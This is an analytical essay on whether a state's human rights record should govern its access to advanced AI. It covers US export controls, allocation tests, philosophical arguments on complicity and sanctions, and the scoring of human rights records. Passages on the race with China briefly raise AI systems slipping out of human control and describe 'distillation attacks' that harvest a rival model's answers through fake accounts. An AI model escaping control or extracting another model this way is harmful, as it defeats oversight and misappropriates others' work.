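# Should a state's human rights record decide its access to advanced AI?

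## What access to advanced AI means and how states decide who gets it

Advanced AI means the most capable general-purpose models of the day, which can write software, find weaknesses in computer networks, and search text, images and recordings at a scale no human staff could match. A few companies build them, using chips from very few suppliers, so a handful of governments and firms can decide which countries get to use them. The United States does much of this through export controls, which require sellers to get permission before sending certain goods or technology abroad. Some people argue that a state's human rights record should settle these decisions. They think governments that abuse people should not receive powerful AI, and governments with better records should hold it or distribute it.

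A human rights record here is what a government has done to people under its power, as monitors, courts and journalists have documented it over a stated period. Access is the ability to use, host or train advanced AI. The allocator is whichever government or company decides who gets access.

### The forms of access

Developers train an AI model by running data through thousands of specialised chips, for months in the case of the biggest models. This produces a file of numbers called weights, and anyone with the file and enough chips can run the model. Chips give a state the most independence, since it can use them to train its own model or run someone else's. They are also unusually easy to control at the point of sale. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, compared their supply chain with the nuclear one. Each of the sensitive goods on the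 nuclear exporters' joint control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, whereas many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies. A government with authority over one of those companies can stop a sale. It can do much less after delivery, when the buyer may pass the chips to someone the government never approved, which export officials call diversion.

A data centre, the building where the chips run, has an owner, but the host state's police and courts can also reach it. *The AI Export Dilemma* (Winter-Levy, 2024) explains why this worries some American security analysts. A host state could more easily steal weights or training data from a site inside its borders, and in a crisis it could seize the site, as Egypt seized the Suez Canal in 1956. A company can also rent computing power in another country over the internet, and so use chips that it could not import. US rules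 now treat large-scale renting of this kind much like a shipment. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule from the US Commerce Department's export control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security, requires an exporter to get a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will supply significant computing power to a company headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. A data centre also needs a licence if it takes on such customers later.

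A company that hosts a model runs it on servers it controls and sends customers only the answers to their requests, not hardware or weights. It can monitor the traffic, refuse a customer or switch the service off. A government with jurisdiction over the company can order it to do so, with immediate effect. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the American developer had to disable two models for all its customers in June 2026, on the day a directive barred foreign nationals from using them.

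Developers release some models only to selected users, typically because a model good at defending computer networks is also good at attacking them. The developer chooses these users, though perhaps no longer alone. Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, relayed reports that Anthropic's and OpenAI's partner lists now need government approval, while the White House calls participation voluntary.

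With open-weight models, by contrast, anyone can download the weights and run them, so the developer decides once, for the whole world, and cannot reverse the decision. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argued in an early paper on AI export controls that restrictions on general-purpose AI software were unlikely to succeed. US regulations no longer have a category for model weights. Officials wrote one in January 2025 and removed it in the rule of November 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). An allocator can still restrict the chips a state needs to run an open-weight model at scale, but it cannot restrict the model itself.

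### Export licences and country groups

An export licence is a government document that permits one particular transaction. About 95 per cent of items exported from the United States need none, according to the International Trade Administration's *U.S. Export Licenses*. Whether a sale needs one depends on the item, the destination, the buyer and the use. Officials classify destinations using a table of country groups, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740*. Group A covers members of the international arrangements that restrict arms, missile, chemical and nuclear exports, together with some close partners, and countries in its column A:5 receive the most favourable treatment. Group B is a long general list. Group D marks countries of concern, with columns for national security, nuclear, chemical and biological, and missile risks, and a fifth, D:5, for countries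 under a US arms embargo. Group E contains four states that Washington embargoes or regards as supporters of terrorism. A country can be in several groups. Saudi Arabia is in B and D, and Israel is in A, B and D. Exports to countries in favourable groups can qualify for licence exceptions, which are standing permissions to ship without applying. For countries in less favourable groups, officials may review applications with a "presumption of denial", which means they start from refusal, or use the milder "case-by-case review". They may also attach conditions to a licence, such as requiring the buyer to screen its own customers so that unauthorised parties cannot log in remotely.

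Officials consider human rights when they review a licence application, not through any column in the table. Under the older US policy, reviewers took into account whether the destination country had violated human rights if the application was for police equipment or similar "crime control" items. In October 2020 the Bureau of Industry and Security extended human rights review to almost every item on its control list, according to its *Human Rights Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2023). Reviewers now weigh the item, the country, the end users, the specific use, the risk of diversion and any safeguards. Under the regulation, they should look favourably on an application unless there is civil disorder in the country or region, or a risk that someone will use the items to violate human rights. A buyer who needs no licence never goes through this review, so a country's group placement can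 matter more than its human rights record.

### Four tests and one invented case

The 2020 change moved from a *threshold test* towards an *end-use test*. Under a threshold test, the allocator refuses any state whose human rights record falls below a fixed line. Under an end-use test, the allocator considers what the item will probably be used for, whatever the recipient's general record. Access could also be decided by a *comparative test*, which gives it to the states with better records than others, or by an *alliance test*, which bases it on political or military alignment with the allocator.

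A hypothetical kingdom has a defence treaty with the allocator and hosts one of its naval bases. It also jails journalists and others who criticise the royal family. Its health ministry applies to buy two thousand AI chips, which hospitals will use to read scans and predict which patients will need intensive care.

Suppose the allocator applies a threshold test that denies the chips to any state that imprisons people for peaceful criticism. The kingdom fails and the hospitals get nothing. If the test instead excludes states that commit torture or extrajudicial killing, the kingdom may well pass. The test is simple to apply once the threshold is set, but choosing the threshold is difficult, and an allocator who already knows the applicants will be tempted to choose one that its friends can meet.

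The result of a comparative test depends on who else is applying. The kingdom looks respectable beside a neighbour that shoots demonstrators and poor beside Denmark. A ranking at least settles who comes first when chips are scarce, but when there are enough for everybody, it doesn't show whether the kingdom is good enough. Rankings also give offence. Winter-Levy quotes an industry source who feared that country-by-country chip quotas would become a "trustometer", a measure of how much Washington trusts each state. A low rank for decency would be more insulting than a low rank for trust.

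Under an end-use test, officials look at the hospitals, the software and the people who will run the machines, and they probably approve the request. But the chips are general-purpose, so the cluster that reads scans by day could match faces in protest footage by night without anything leaving the building. Approval therefore depends on whether the allocator can check how the chips are used, through usage logs, inspections or a foreign operator. The kingdom's record also matters, because a government that jails its critics has given officials a reason to doubt its assurances. The arrests disqualify the kingdom under the threshold test, but under the end-use test they are evidence about how the chips will be used, and strong safeguards can outweigh them.

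An alliance test approves the kingdom most quickly, because the kingdom has the treaty and the base and the test does not consider the journalists. The United States used similar reasoning when it moved the United Arab Emirates into column A:5 in July 2026. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) cited as reasons military partnership, opposition to Iran, trade, investment and the country's own export controls.

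Changing one fact at a time shows what each test responds to.

| The kingdom's situation | Comparative | Threshold (no jailing of peaceful critics) | End-use | Alliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As described | Depends on the other applicants | Refuse | Approve, with checks | Approve |
| It frees its critics and arrests no more | Better chance | Approve, once the arrests fall outside the stated period | Approve, perhaps with lighter checks | Approve |
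| The buyer is the interior ministry, for use on protest footage | No change | Refuse | Refuse | Approve |
| It leaves the alliance | No change | Refuse | Approve, with checks | Refuse |

The form of access matters as well. The allocator might turn down the order for chips and offer the hospitals a hosted medical model instead. An end-use test is much easier to run on a hosted model, since the company can see what the ministry is doing and cut it off the same day. The form of access makes no difference to a threshold test unless the allocator sets different thresholds for different forms. It is sensible to do so, which means deciding on each form separately rather than granting or refusing "access to AI" as a whole.

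### Who may build, who may buy, who may withhold

People who argue about AI and human rights records often treat three questions as one: who should build powerful AI first, who may buy it, and who may withhold it from others. Belfield answers the first two separately, suggesting that the United States and its allies build it in a joint project. For sales, Belfield proposes a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which a state could import advanced chips only if an international agency had certified its regulation of the most capable AI. The "strategy of control" that Winter-Levy describes combines the two questions. A small club would keep physical control of the means to develop and deploy the most advanced systems. It would certainly include Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom alongside the United States, and probably Japan, the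 Netherlands and South Korea, while India, Türkiye and the Gulf monarchies would stay outside. Someone could accept that club as the right place to build AI and still think that it should sell hosted models to nearly everyone.

A state's human rights record bears most directly on who may buy advanced AI. The buyer is a government, and its past treatment of people is at least some evidence of how it would use a tool for watching and sorting them. The record can also matter apart from any prediction. The Bureau of Industry and Security lists as one purpose of its controls to "distance the United States" from abuses, and a seller might not want to supply a government that tortures people even if refusing would not reduce the torture.

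Human rights records can help decide who should build advanced AI first only by comparing the likely builders. No state has a perfect record, so if somebody is going to build the technology, the question is which likely builder would be least dangerous. Even then, the records are weak evidence for two reasons. Most current builders are companies, which have no human rights record in the sense used here, although the governments that can give them orders do. And how a state treats prisoners and protesters does not show whether it can keep an AI system under control or protect the weights from theft.

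Who may withhold advanced AI is partly a legal question, and the allocator's own human rights record does not affect the legal answer. The United States, for example, can refuse a licence under its own statutes whatever has happened in its own prisons. It is also a moral question. Philosophers use the word *standing* for a person's or state's entitlement to blame others, which on a common view a hypocrite loses. An allocator's own record could therefore affect whether it may refuse the kingdom as a punishment, or morally criticise it while refusing. It is much less clear that the record matters when the allocator blames nobody and refuses only because it expects the interior ministry to end up with the hospitals' chips.

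## The argument from moral track record, premise by premise

People who want AI access to follow human rights records rarely spell out all their reasoning. In full, it has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Powerful AI enlarges what a government can do to people.
2. A government's human rights record is evidence of how it will use that power.
3. Suppliers should not contribute to grave wrongs that they can foresee.
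4. Denying AI to governments with bad records prevents more harm than it causes.
5. So access to powerful AI should follow the human rights record.

If the premises are true, a supplier should refuse to supply governments whose records make grave abuse likely. The premises don't show, as some people conclude, that the government with the best record should own the technology or distribute it to everyone else, unless somebody is bound to build it anyway.

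Premises 3 and 4 also belong to different moral outlooks. Someone who thinks it wrong to sell thumbscrews to a torturer, even if he could buy them next door, does not need premise 4, while someone who only wants fewer people to be tortured does not need premise 3. The two will agree except when refusing to sell would make no difference to how many people are tortured.

### What AI adds to a government's power

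A dictator needs many police, informers and censors, who cost money and sometimes refuse orders. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that this dependence on people restrains today's autocracies, because there are limits to how inhumane most people are willing to be, and that AI would remove the restraint. He has in mind systems that outdo Nobel Prize winners in most fields and run as millions of copies, a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He warns that swarms of armed drones could follow every citizen, and that surveillance systems could read the world's electronic messages and list everyone who disagrees with the government, including people who had never said so outright. AI companions that had known someone for years could persuade that person to be loyal, and a "virtual Bismarck" could advise rulers on strategy.

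Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper published that May on competition with China, also starts from the point that authoritarian rule has always depended on human enforcers, and that powerful AI "may remove that dependency". Its evidence is Xinjiang, the region of western China where state security agencies use facial recognition, biometric data and communications surveillance on a huge scale. This is good evidence that computers let police watch many more people, but weaker evidence that a government could do without police, since they still ran the system and made the arrests. Premise 1 is therefore already true in a modest form, but the claim that AI could replace human enforcers is a forecast.

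AI would also enlarge the power of governments with good records. Amodei gives an American example. Recording every conversation on the street would probably not breach the US Constitution, and until now nobody could have sorted through the recordings, but AI could transcribe them all and work out the loyalties of most citizens. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), expects the foundations of democracy to stop working by default once democracies no longer need their people as workers, soldiers and officials.

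This is a problem for premise 2. A human rights record shows what a government did while it still needed people to carry out its orders. If it behaved well partly because its police would have refused to do worse, its good record is poor evidence of what it would do with machines that cannot refuse. A bad record is still useful evidence, because a government that found willing torturers is unlikely to become gentler when it no longer needs them. Together, premises 1 and 2 therefore make a better case for denying AI to governments with bad records than for trusting governments with good ones.

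### Contributing to wrongs

Philosophers have developed premise 3 mainly in work on the arms trade and sanctions. James Christensen's *Weapons, Security, & Oppression* (2015) starts from the right to physical safety. States need weapons to protect their citizens, and some cannot make their own, so selling arms can be legitimate. But the same right means that no state may take away anyone's safety, at home or abroad. On Christensen's view, a state that arms a regime that tortures its people helps with the torture and becomes complicit in it.

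Christensen listed four ways in which arms contribute to human rights abuses. They give security forces the tools to maim and kill. They strengthen the state against dissidents at home and against outsiders who might step in to protect people. And because a sale is a form of cooperation, the regime learns that it can go on abusing people and keep its partners. The main example is Uzbekistan, which received large quantities of American weapons after the attacks of September 2001 even though, by 2006, the US State Department was reporting systematic torture there.

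Governments often answer that they must protect their own citizens, and that an oppressive regime can be useful against terrorists. Christensen replied that they would have to show that arming the regime makes anyone safer, since it can also drive recruits to the regime's enemies. They would also have to show that their citizens lack adequate security, not merely the most security possible, and that no better means exist. Even then, a government owes its citizens only the protection it can provide by permissible means. A mother whose child needs a heart transplant may not kill a stranger for the heart. Amodei concedes in a footnote that large data centres in undemocratic countries might help democracies compete with China. If Christensen is right, that benefit would not by itself excuse helping the host government torture people.

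The argument applies more fully to weapons than to chips. Christensen, in *Selling Arms and Expressing Harm* (2020), calls weapons "other-affecting products". People buy them to do something to someone else, so a seller should presume that arming a bad regime will hurt the innocent. That presumption also fits a system for picking faces out of a crowd, but not a general-purpose chip. A seller therefore needs some evidence about the buyer of a chip to justify suspicion.

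Chips are more like oil in this respect, and Cécile Fabre's theory of economic sanctions covers goods of every kind. According to Christian Barry's review of her book *Economic Statecraft*, people have a presumptive right to trade across borders, which they can lose by using trade to violate human rights or by supplying those who do. Selling luxuries to a regime contributes less directly, by making life easier for the rulers, but sellers who profit may still owe something to the victims. Fabre also requires a sanction to be necessary, reasonably effective and in proportion to the harm it does. Officials often cannot tell whether a sanction meets these conditions, and Fabre thinks they should then lean towards not imposing it, because wrongfully doing harm is worse than wrongfully allowing it. That favours narrow measures against particular abusers over refusing chips to a whole country.

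Barry objects that a government which lets its companies trade with a regime is involved in that trade, because its laws treat the deals as valid. It risks contributing to harm whether or not it allows the trade. The objection is especially strong for advanced chips, since many of those sales need the government's licence.

Sellers also argue that the regime will just buy elsewhere. Philip Hammond, then British foreign secretary, said so after Hong Kong's police used British tear gas on pro-democracy protesters in 2014. Christensen replied that an extra seller pushes down the price, that its goods may be better than anyone else's, and that a country that sells cannot persuade others to stop. Some sales also cause what Christensen calls an expressed harm, a harm conveyed by the act of selling, in addition to any harm another seller would have done. The point about quality applies most strongly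 to the best AI chips, which very few companies can make, and does not apply to an open-weight model that the regime has already downloaded.

### Four reasons to refuse

Two officials can agree that access should depend on a state's human rights record and still want different rules, because they have different reasons for refusing access. An official may want to prevent misuse, avoid complicity in it, punish past abuses, or encourage reform.

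An official who wants to prevent misuse applies an end-use test, in which the state's record is one piece of evidence and the item, the buyer and the safeguards may be just as informative. The record is a poor guide to future misuse if the people who committed past crimes are gone, or if the record is clean but the generals are planning a coup.

If a supplier wants to avoid complicity, the buyer's general record matters less than whether the item would help with the abuse. The supplier has this reason to refuse even if the abuse would happen anyway. But if any cooperation helps a regime by showing that it need not change, as Christensen suggests, almost all trade involves complicity, and the result is close to a threshold test.

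Punishment responds to past conduct, so a government that tortured people last year deserves a penalty even if it has since stopped, and even if nobody could misuse the chips. A just punishment must also be proportionate to the crime and imposed by an allocator entitled to impose it, and here much of it would fall on the wrong people, such as hospital patients. Reward has the opposite flaw, because a government could earn chips by decades of good behaviour just as it was turning bad. In Fabre's theory, a regime that uses trade to violate rights loses its right to complain when others cut it off. That loss only makes sanctions permissible, though it may look like punishment. Lisa Hecht (2020), in a review of *Economic Statecraft*, describes the purpose of sanctions as deterring violations.

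An official who wants reform has to look at changes in the record rather than its level. The government must be able to meet the conditions, and the allocator must provide the promised access when it does, even if much repression continues. Fabre defends conditions of this kind on development aid, arguing that a government receives aid on behalf of its citizens, so donors may insist that it spend the money on citizens' rights, though they should defer to recipients where people reasonably disagree about which policies work. Christensen rejects weapons as an inducement because they make oppression easier and other inducements exist. Surveillance software is unsuitable for the same reason, but a hosted medical model might work quite well.

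The hypothetical kingdom that jails its critics and wants AI chips for its hospitals gets different answers depending on the allocator's reason.

| Situation | Preventing misuse | Avoiding complicity | Punishment | Encouraging reform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The hospitals order chips | Approve, with checks | Approve, if the checks work | Refuse | Refuse until the critics go free |
| The kingdom then frees its critics | Approve, with lighter checks | Approve, as before | Refuse until the penalty ends | Approve at once |
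| The interior ministry orders chips for use on protest footage, and another seller would supply them | Little point in refusing | Refuse | Refuse | Refusal has little leverage |

Premises 2 and 3 almost explicitly give preventing misuse and avoiding complicity as reasons to consider a state's record. The numbered argument doesn't mention the other two reasons, desert and reform. An allocator that switches among the four can justify nearly any decision. For example, it can supply an ally because the ally is improving and refuse a rival because of something the rival did twenty years ago.

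### Democracies and good records

Amodei and Anthropic mostly argue from a state's regime type rather than its human rights record. Regime type covers how rulers gain and lose power and what elections, courts and newspapers can do to stop them, while a human rights record covers what the government has done to people.

Amodei worries about actors with the most access to AI, the most political power or a history of repression. Amodei ranks the Chinese Communist Party first, followed by democracies that are competitive in AI, undemocratic countries with large data centres, and AI companies. A ranking by human rights record would hardly treat democracies as a greater worry than those undemocratic countries. Amodei does because most of those countries cannot build frontier models, though they could seize the data centres on their soil. A history of repression matters mainly in the entry on China,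 where Amodei mentions the Uyghurs.

Amodei uses this ranking to argue for selling no chips, chip-making tools or data centres to the Chinese Communist Party, and for equipping democratic armies and intelligence services with AI. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* reported that critics pointed to Anthropic's $200 million Pentagon contract.

But Amodei also sets limits on democracies, which he argues should use AI for defence except in ways that would make them more like their autocratic adversaries. He rules out mass propaganda and mass surveillance of their own citizens entirely. He asks for extreme care with fully autonomous weapons and AI strategic advice, rather than a ban, because they have legitimate defensive uses. His main fear is that a handful of people could run a drone army without anyone else's cooperation. He proposes civil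 liberties laws, perhaps a constitutional amendment, oversight from outside the executive, and an international taboo under which the worst abuses might count as crimes against humanity.

These limits concern what a government does with AI, regardless of its past. Amodei does not propose that a democracy that crosses a red line should lose access. Anthropic did restrict the Pentagon's military use of its models. According to Jacobin's *The New Cold War Will Be Powered by AI* (2026), the company's sympathisers saw the White House's June ban on foreign use of Anthropic's latest models as retaliation.

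Anthropic's *2028* paper has less about limits and more about winning. It describes two versions of 2028. In one, Washington has tightened its controls and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead. In the other, Chinese models are only a few months behind because of smuggled chips, data centres rented abroad and "distillation attacks", in which a company uses fake accounts to collect a rival model's answers and trains its own model on them. Anthropic wants the US government to close these routes and promote exports of American AI. The export recommendation sets no condition on how buyers treat their people, so a government with a terrible record could buy American AI as long as it wasn't China. Almost all of Anthropic's evidence of repression concerns one government, but its conclusion covers authoritarian regimes in general.

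There is still a decent argument for preferring regime type. If AI removes the restraint that human enforcers provide, legal and political restraints will have to replace it, and the strength of a country's courts may be a better guide than a record built up under the old conditions. Amodei weakens this argument by warning that AI tools need so few operators that a democratic government could bypass its safeguards, which are already eroding in some places. An allocator would therefore have to check whether a country's safeguards work, not just whether it is called a democracy.

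Judging a state by its regime type and judging it by its record can lead to opposite decisions. When Christensen wrote in 2020, one well-known index classed Hong Kong as partly free and another as a flawed democracy. Yet its police had fired tear gas at peaceful protesters in 2014, and in July 2015 Britain licensed a company to sell Hong Kong unlimited quantities more. The police's conduct was a reason to refuse the licence, but the index labels were not. Conversely, the kingdom would still be a monarchy if it freed every prisoner, so it would still fail a test that admits only democracies.

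### Racing the autocracies

In an earlier essay, Amodei called for an "entente", a coalition of democracies that would take the lead in powerful AI by building quickly and keeping chips from its adversaries. The coalition would then share the benefits with countries that supported its strategy for promoting democracy. This offer rewards support for the coalition, so it is closer to an alliance test than to a judgement of how a government treats its people.

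In *The Hopium Wars*, Max Tegmark (2024), whose research group at MIT works on AI safety, called the entente a suicide race, which both sides lose if either finishes, rather than an arms race, which leaves the winner better off than the loser. He expects companies to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at essentially all cognitive tasks, before anyone knows how to control it. If the West races, China will too, and both will cut corners. Whose human rights record is better will then matter little, because neither government will be in charge. Tegmark wants each country to set safety standards for AI out of self-interest, as countries do for drugs and aircraft, and to allow only tools that people can control.

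If Tegmark is right, the better government should not hurry to build powerful AI first. There is still a strong case for refusing chips to a government that would use them to hunt dissidents. Mowshowitz combines the two positions. He agrees with Amodei on chip controls but doubts that an aggressively adversarial framing leads to good outcomes.

Amodei answers that chip controls slow the autocracies by a few years, which the democracies can use to build more carefully. Anthropic adds that a neck-and-neck race would push companies to skip safety measures and make governments reluctant to regulate. But a lead over China won't slow American companies down unless they also stop racing one another. Amodei wants laws to ensure this, and admits that US policymakers have largely rejected even modest proposals. This favours Tegmark, at least for now. The two also weigh the dangers differently. As a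 commenter on Tegmark's essay noted, much depends on whether losing control of AI is a greater risk than permanent authoritarian rule.

### Aggression abroad

Current Affairs' *AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination* (2026) objects to a different step. It argues that authoritarianism is an internal characteristic of a country, and that a government that oppresses its own people does not necessarily threaten people elsewhere. Anyone worried about who will get AI weapons first should therefore look at countries' records of aggression, and it argues that the United States' record is far worse than China's. It cites the Vietnam War, the overthrow of foreign governments, the wars after 2001, the killing of suspected drug traffickers in the Caribbean and the seizure of Venezuela's president. It also warns of a security dilemma, in which one country mistakes another's defensive measures for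 preparations to attack and arms in response.

The objection works against one of Amodei's two fears, that an autocracy with powerful AI would dominate other countries. A state's mistreatment of prisoners is weak evidence that it would do so, and Mowshowitz also names the United States as the country most likely to use AI to impose its will on others. But the comparison with China is less one-sided than the magazine presents it, since China invaded Vietnam in 1979. A record of restraint abroad also has the same weakness as one at home, because a country may have kept the peace only while it lacked the means to win a war.

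The other fear is for people inside the autocracy, and the objection does not answer it. Current Affairs agrees that AI-assisted repression in China would be disturbing, but sees no reason for the United States to fear it. People can care about human rights there without being afraid for their own country. Christensen counts both regimes that oppress their own people and regimes that attack others as "outlaw states", because people on either side of a border have a right to safety. An allocator that takes this seriously has to assess oppression and aggression separately, and may find that the more oppressive of two rivals is the less aggressive.

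### Better than the rival

One rival may be better than the other overall while both fall below any decent minimum. If a club has to appoint as treasurer either someone who has embezzled once or someone who has embezzled ten times, it should choose the first. But it could also leave the post empty, or require two signatures on every cheque.

Having a better record than a rival justifies giving a state access only if one of the two will get the technology anyway, supplying the better one would hold back the worse, and the difference in their records predicts a difference in how they would use it. People who argue from the race with China assume the first condition. That may be true of building powerful AI, but it is usually false of selling it, because a supplier can refuse both customers if both have bad records.

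Helping the lesser evil is sometimes right. Christensen's article for The Conversation, *Can selling weapons to oppressive and violent states ever be justified*, gives the example of the weapons that the United States sent to the Soviet Union during the Second World War, which helped the Red Army resist the Nazis. The case for sending them did not depend on Stalin deserving them. Christensen (2019) points out in *Arming the Outlaws* that an oppressive state can itself be the victim of wrongful aggression, and that its citizens may be better off if it can defend itself. Christensen thinks such cases are rare. To be justified, sending weapons must also be better than every alternative, including other kinds of help, and the weapons can end up with third parties.

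A justification of this kind lasts only as long as the threat, and it does not cover using the weapons on the recipient's own people. Those limits are hard to enforce when the supplier cannot take the goods back. Christensen pointed out that a state arming rebels can recall its own troops and jets but not the rifles it has handed over, unless someone invents weapons that the supplier can destroy remotely. A hosted AI model already works much like that, because the company can switch it off. If a government qualifies only as the lesser evil, the case for giving it hosted access is much stronger than the case for giving it chips or weights.

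## Whether a human rights record predicts misuse of AI

People who would tie AI access to human rights records assume that a government's past treatment of people is evidence of how it will use powerful AI. To check that, whoever allocates access would have to know each government's record and how often governments with similar records misuse AI. Political scientists have scored the records of most countries back to the 1970s. Very few have studied the misuse of AI, mostly looking at facial recognition, so much of the evidence has to come from research on ordinary repression and on war.

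### From reports to scores

The Political Terror Scale grades countries from 1, where torture is rare and nobody goes to prison for their views, to 5, where the whole population lives in terror. It covers government violations of physical integrity rights, such as torture, killing, kidnapping and political imprisonment. According to *The Political Terror Scale (PTS) Codebook* (Haschke, 2025), at least two people read an annual report on a country, and each chooses a level. They agree about 80 per cent of the time, and otherwise they discuss the score or bring in a third reader. They may use only what is in the report, even if they have other information, and when unsure between two levels they must choose the milder one. A country can get three scores in a year, one each from the reports of Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and the US State Department.

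The Political Terror Scale's researchers grade reports on human rights, and in *Boundaries, Borders, and Front Lines* they complain that people often mistake a score for a verdict on the country itself. Their rules also leave out conduct that matters for AI. Coders count only what a state does inside its own borders. The UN's humanitarian office found that Israeli forces killed 132 Palestinians in the West Bank and Gaza in 2019, but the codebook lets coders count at most the 33 who died at the Gaza fence. Coders also leave out the killing of a Chechen exile in Berlin, which German prosecutors blamed on Russian intelligence. Surveillance is not on the list of violations, so a government that used AI to follow every dissident but arrested none of them could score 1, the best score.

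CIRIGHTS, another dataset, covers more rights. Rundlett, Izadi and colleagues (2024), in *Global RIghts Project 2024 Report*, used its data on 24 rights, including workers' rights, to grade each country. Iceland scored highest, with 97.9 (an A), and Iran and Afghanistan scored lowest. CIRIGHTS grew out of an older dataset called CIRI. Wood and Gibney, in *The Political Terror Scale (PTS)*, noted that the CIRI and PTS coders worked from the same source material, which is part of the reason the two datasets agree when they do.

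V-Dem, a research project at the University of Gothenburg, typically has five or more people who know a country well rate each indicator, such as how far the government censors the media. It combines the ratings into indices from 0 to 1 and publishes the margin of uncertainty. V-Dem recalculates the scores for all past years with each release, according to *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026), so a government that just missed a threshold last year might pass it when that year's score is revised. Freedom House, an American non-profit organisation, awards up to 40 points for political rights and 60 for civil liberties. Both projects' scores describe a country's regime type more than its human rights record.

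The Human Rights Measurement Initiative also questions people directly, in this case human rights researchers and lawyers. Chad Clay, one of its founders, wrote in an article republished by Columbia Gorge News (2026) that it does this because public reports miss abuses that experts know about, especially in secretive and repressive countries. The initiative's civil and political data cover only 62 countries so far.

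The latest Political Terror Scale release, for 2024, shows how far monitors agree when the same researchers grade all of them.

| Source of the report | Reports graded | Level 1 (best) | Levels 4 and 5 (worst) |
|---|---|---|---|
| US State Department | 198 | 65 (33%) | 37 (19%) |
| Amnesty International | 153 | 32 (21%) | 35 (23%) |
| Human Rights Watch | 104 | 7 (7%) | 39 (38%) |

Part of the large gap between the percentages comes from coverage, because Human Rights Watch writes about far fewer countries and probably chooses the troubled ones. This is one reason the Political Terror Scale's *Missingness and Comparability of Scores* warns against averaging the scores to fill gaps. The three sources put almost the same number of reports in the two worst levels. The countries may differ, but the totals suggest that monitors roughly agree on how many governments are terrible and disagree more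 about which are good. An allocator that refuses only the worst governments could probably use any of the three, but one that requires a clean record would get a different list from each.

### A standard that moves

Average human rights scores hardly changed between the late 1970s and 2010, although more countries held elections and human rights norms spread. Fariss (2014), in *Respect for Human Rights has Improved Over Time*, argues that governments improved while monitors began to look harder for abuse, look in more places and classify more acts as abuse. In the 1960s and early 1970s Amnesty concentrated on political prisoners, and it did not document Guatemala's frequent disappearances until 1976. In 1999 the European Court of Human Rights said that it might in future classify as torture some acts it had previously called inhuman and degrading treatment. The State Department's reports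 on Guatemala also became much longer between 1981 and 2001. Coders gave the country a worse grade for torture in 2001 than in 1991, and Fariss points out that this may be only because they had longer reports to read.

To separate the two effects, Fariss treated each country's true level of repression in each year as a hidden quantity that published scores measure imperfectly. In existing models, a given score meant the same thing every year. Fariss allowed the meaning of the report-based scores to drift, so that a government could get the same bad score for less abuse in 2005 than in 1980. For a stable reference, Fariss used lists of genocides, mass killings and other extreme events, whose compilers correct old entries as evidence turns up, whereas nobody updates scores coded from old annual reports. The resulting estimates, which cover 9,267 country-years from 1949 to 2010, show that respect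 for physical integrity rights improved.

The model's results depend heavily on those lists of extreme events. If governments gave up massacres but tortured as many prisoners as before, the model could show a general improvement that had not happened. Cingranelli, one of the creators of CIRI, and Filippov dispute that the standard has moved, and Fariss replied that they had provided little evidence. The University of Rhode Island reported in *URI-based Global RIghts Project report spotlights continued troubling trends* (2025) that atrocities by governments had reached a record in 2022. Because the standard may have moved, some of that rise could be due to better counting.

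Changes in monitoring matter little to an allocator that compares governments in a single year, since monitors hold them all to roughly the same standard. But an allocator that wants to reward reform has to account for these changes, because a government might torture fewer people every year and still see no improvement in its score if monitors were getting better at finding victims. Its score might even get worse if it opened its prisons to inspectors.

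### The State Department's reports

American officials wrote much of the source material for these scores. In the 1970s Congress restricted aid to governments that engage in "a consistent pattern of gross violations" of human rights, and it told the State Department to report every year on conditions abroad. Embassy staff write the first drafts. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Global Human Rights* (2025), the reports came to be widely respected as their quality improved.

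In August 2025 the US State Department published much thinner human rights reports, covering 2024, with no dedicated sections on fair trials, privacy, freedom of assembly, freedom of movement or elections. Freedom House (2025) noted that the sections on prison conditions and corruption had also gone. An NPR analysis carried by Michigan Public (2025) found that the reports were about one third as long as the year before, and that those on El Salvador and Moldova were more than 75 per cent shorter. In the El Salvador report, the department claimed there were "no credible reports of significant human rights abuses". According to Opinio Juris' *The Trump Administration's Subversion of the State Department's Human Rights Reporting* (2025), the report on Israel shrank from 103 pages to nine.

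Officials said they had streamlined the reports to follow the law more closely. Human Rights Watch (2025) accused the administration of manipulating the findings on certain countries. But a former assistant secretary of state for human rights, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, thought the reports were still generally honest and that earlier editions had also been unbalanced, with too much attention to Israel.

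The cuts have not obviously changed overall scores on the Political Terror Scale so far. Its *2024 PTS Release* (2024) found that 32.5 per cent of the State Department's reports for 2023 earned the best level, and the figure for 2024 is 32.8 per cent. This makes some sense, since the law still requires the department to report on torture and arbitrary detention. But totals can hide changes for particular countries. A coder who may use only the report has little reason to give El Salvador a bad score, whatever they know about its prisons. The scores based on Amnesty and Human Rights Watch reports remain as a check. CIRIGHTS may be more vulnerable because it also grades freedoms that the department stopped covering separately, but the data behind its December 2025 atrocity figures ended in 2022, before the cuts.

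For predicting misuse of AI, the removal of the sections on privacy and assembly may matter most, because a reader would look there to learn whether a government reads its citizens' messages or photographs their marches. The Congressional Research Service cites reports that in November 2025 the department told embassies to cover diversity policies and abortion, and that it is unclear whether officials will restore what they removed in the next edition.

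### How the United States scores

The State Department's human rights reports cover only foreign countries, so evidence on the American record has to come from others. The UN's regular review of that record is also no longer a source, because on 10 November 2026 the United States failed for the second time to take part. Human Rights Watch's *US Failure to Undergo UN Rights Review Should Not be Tolerated* (2026) calls this unprecedented.

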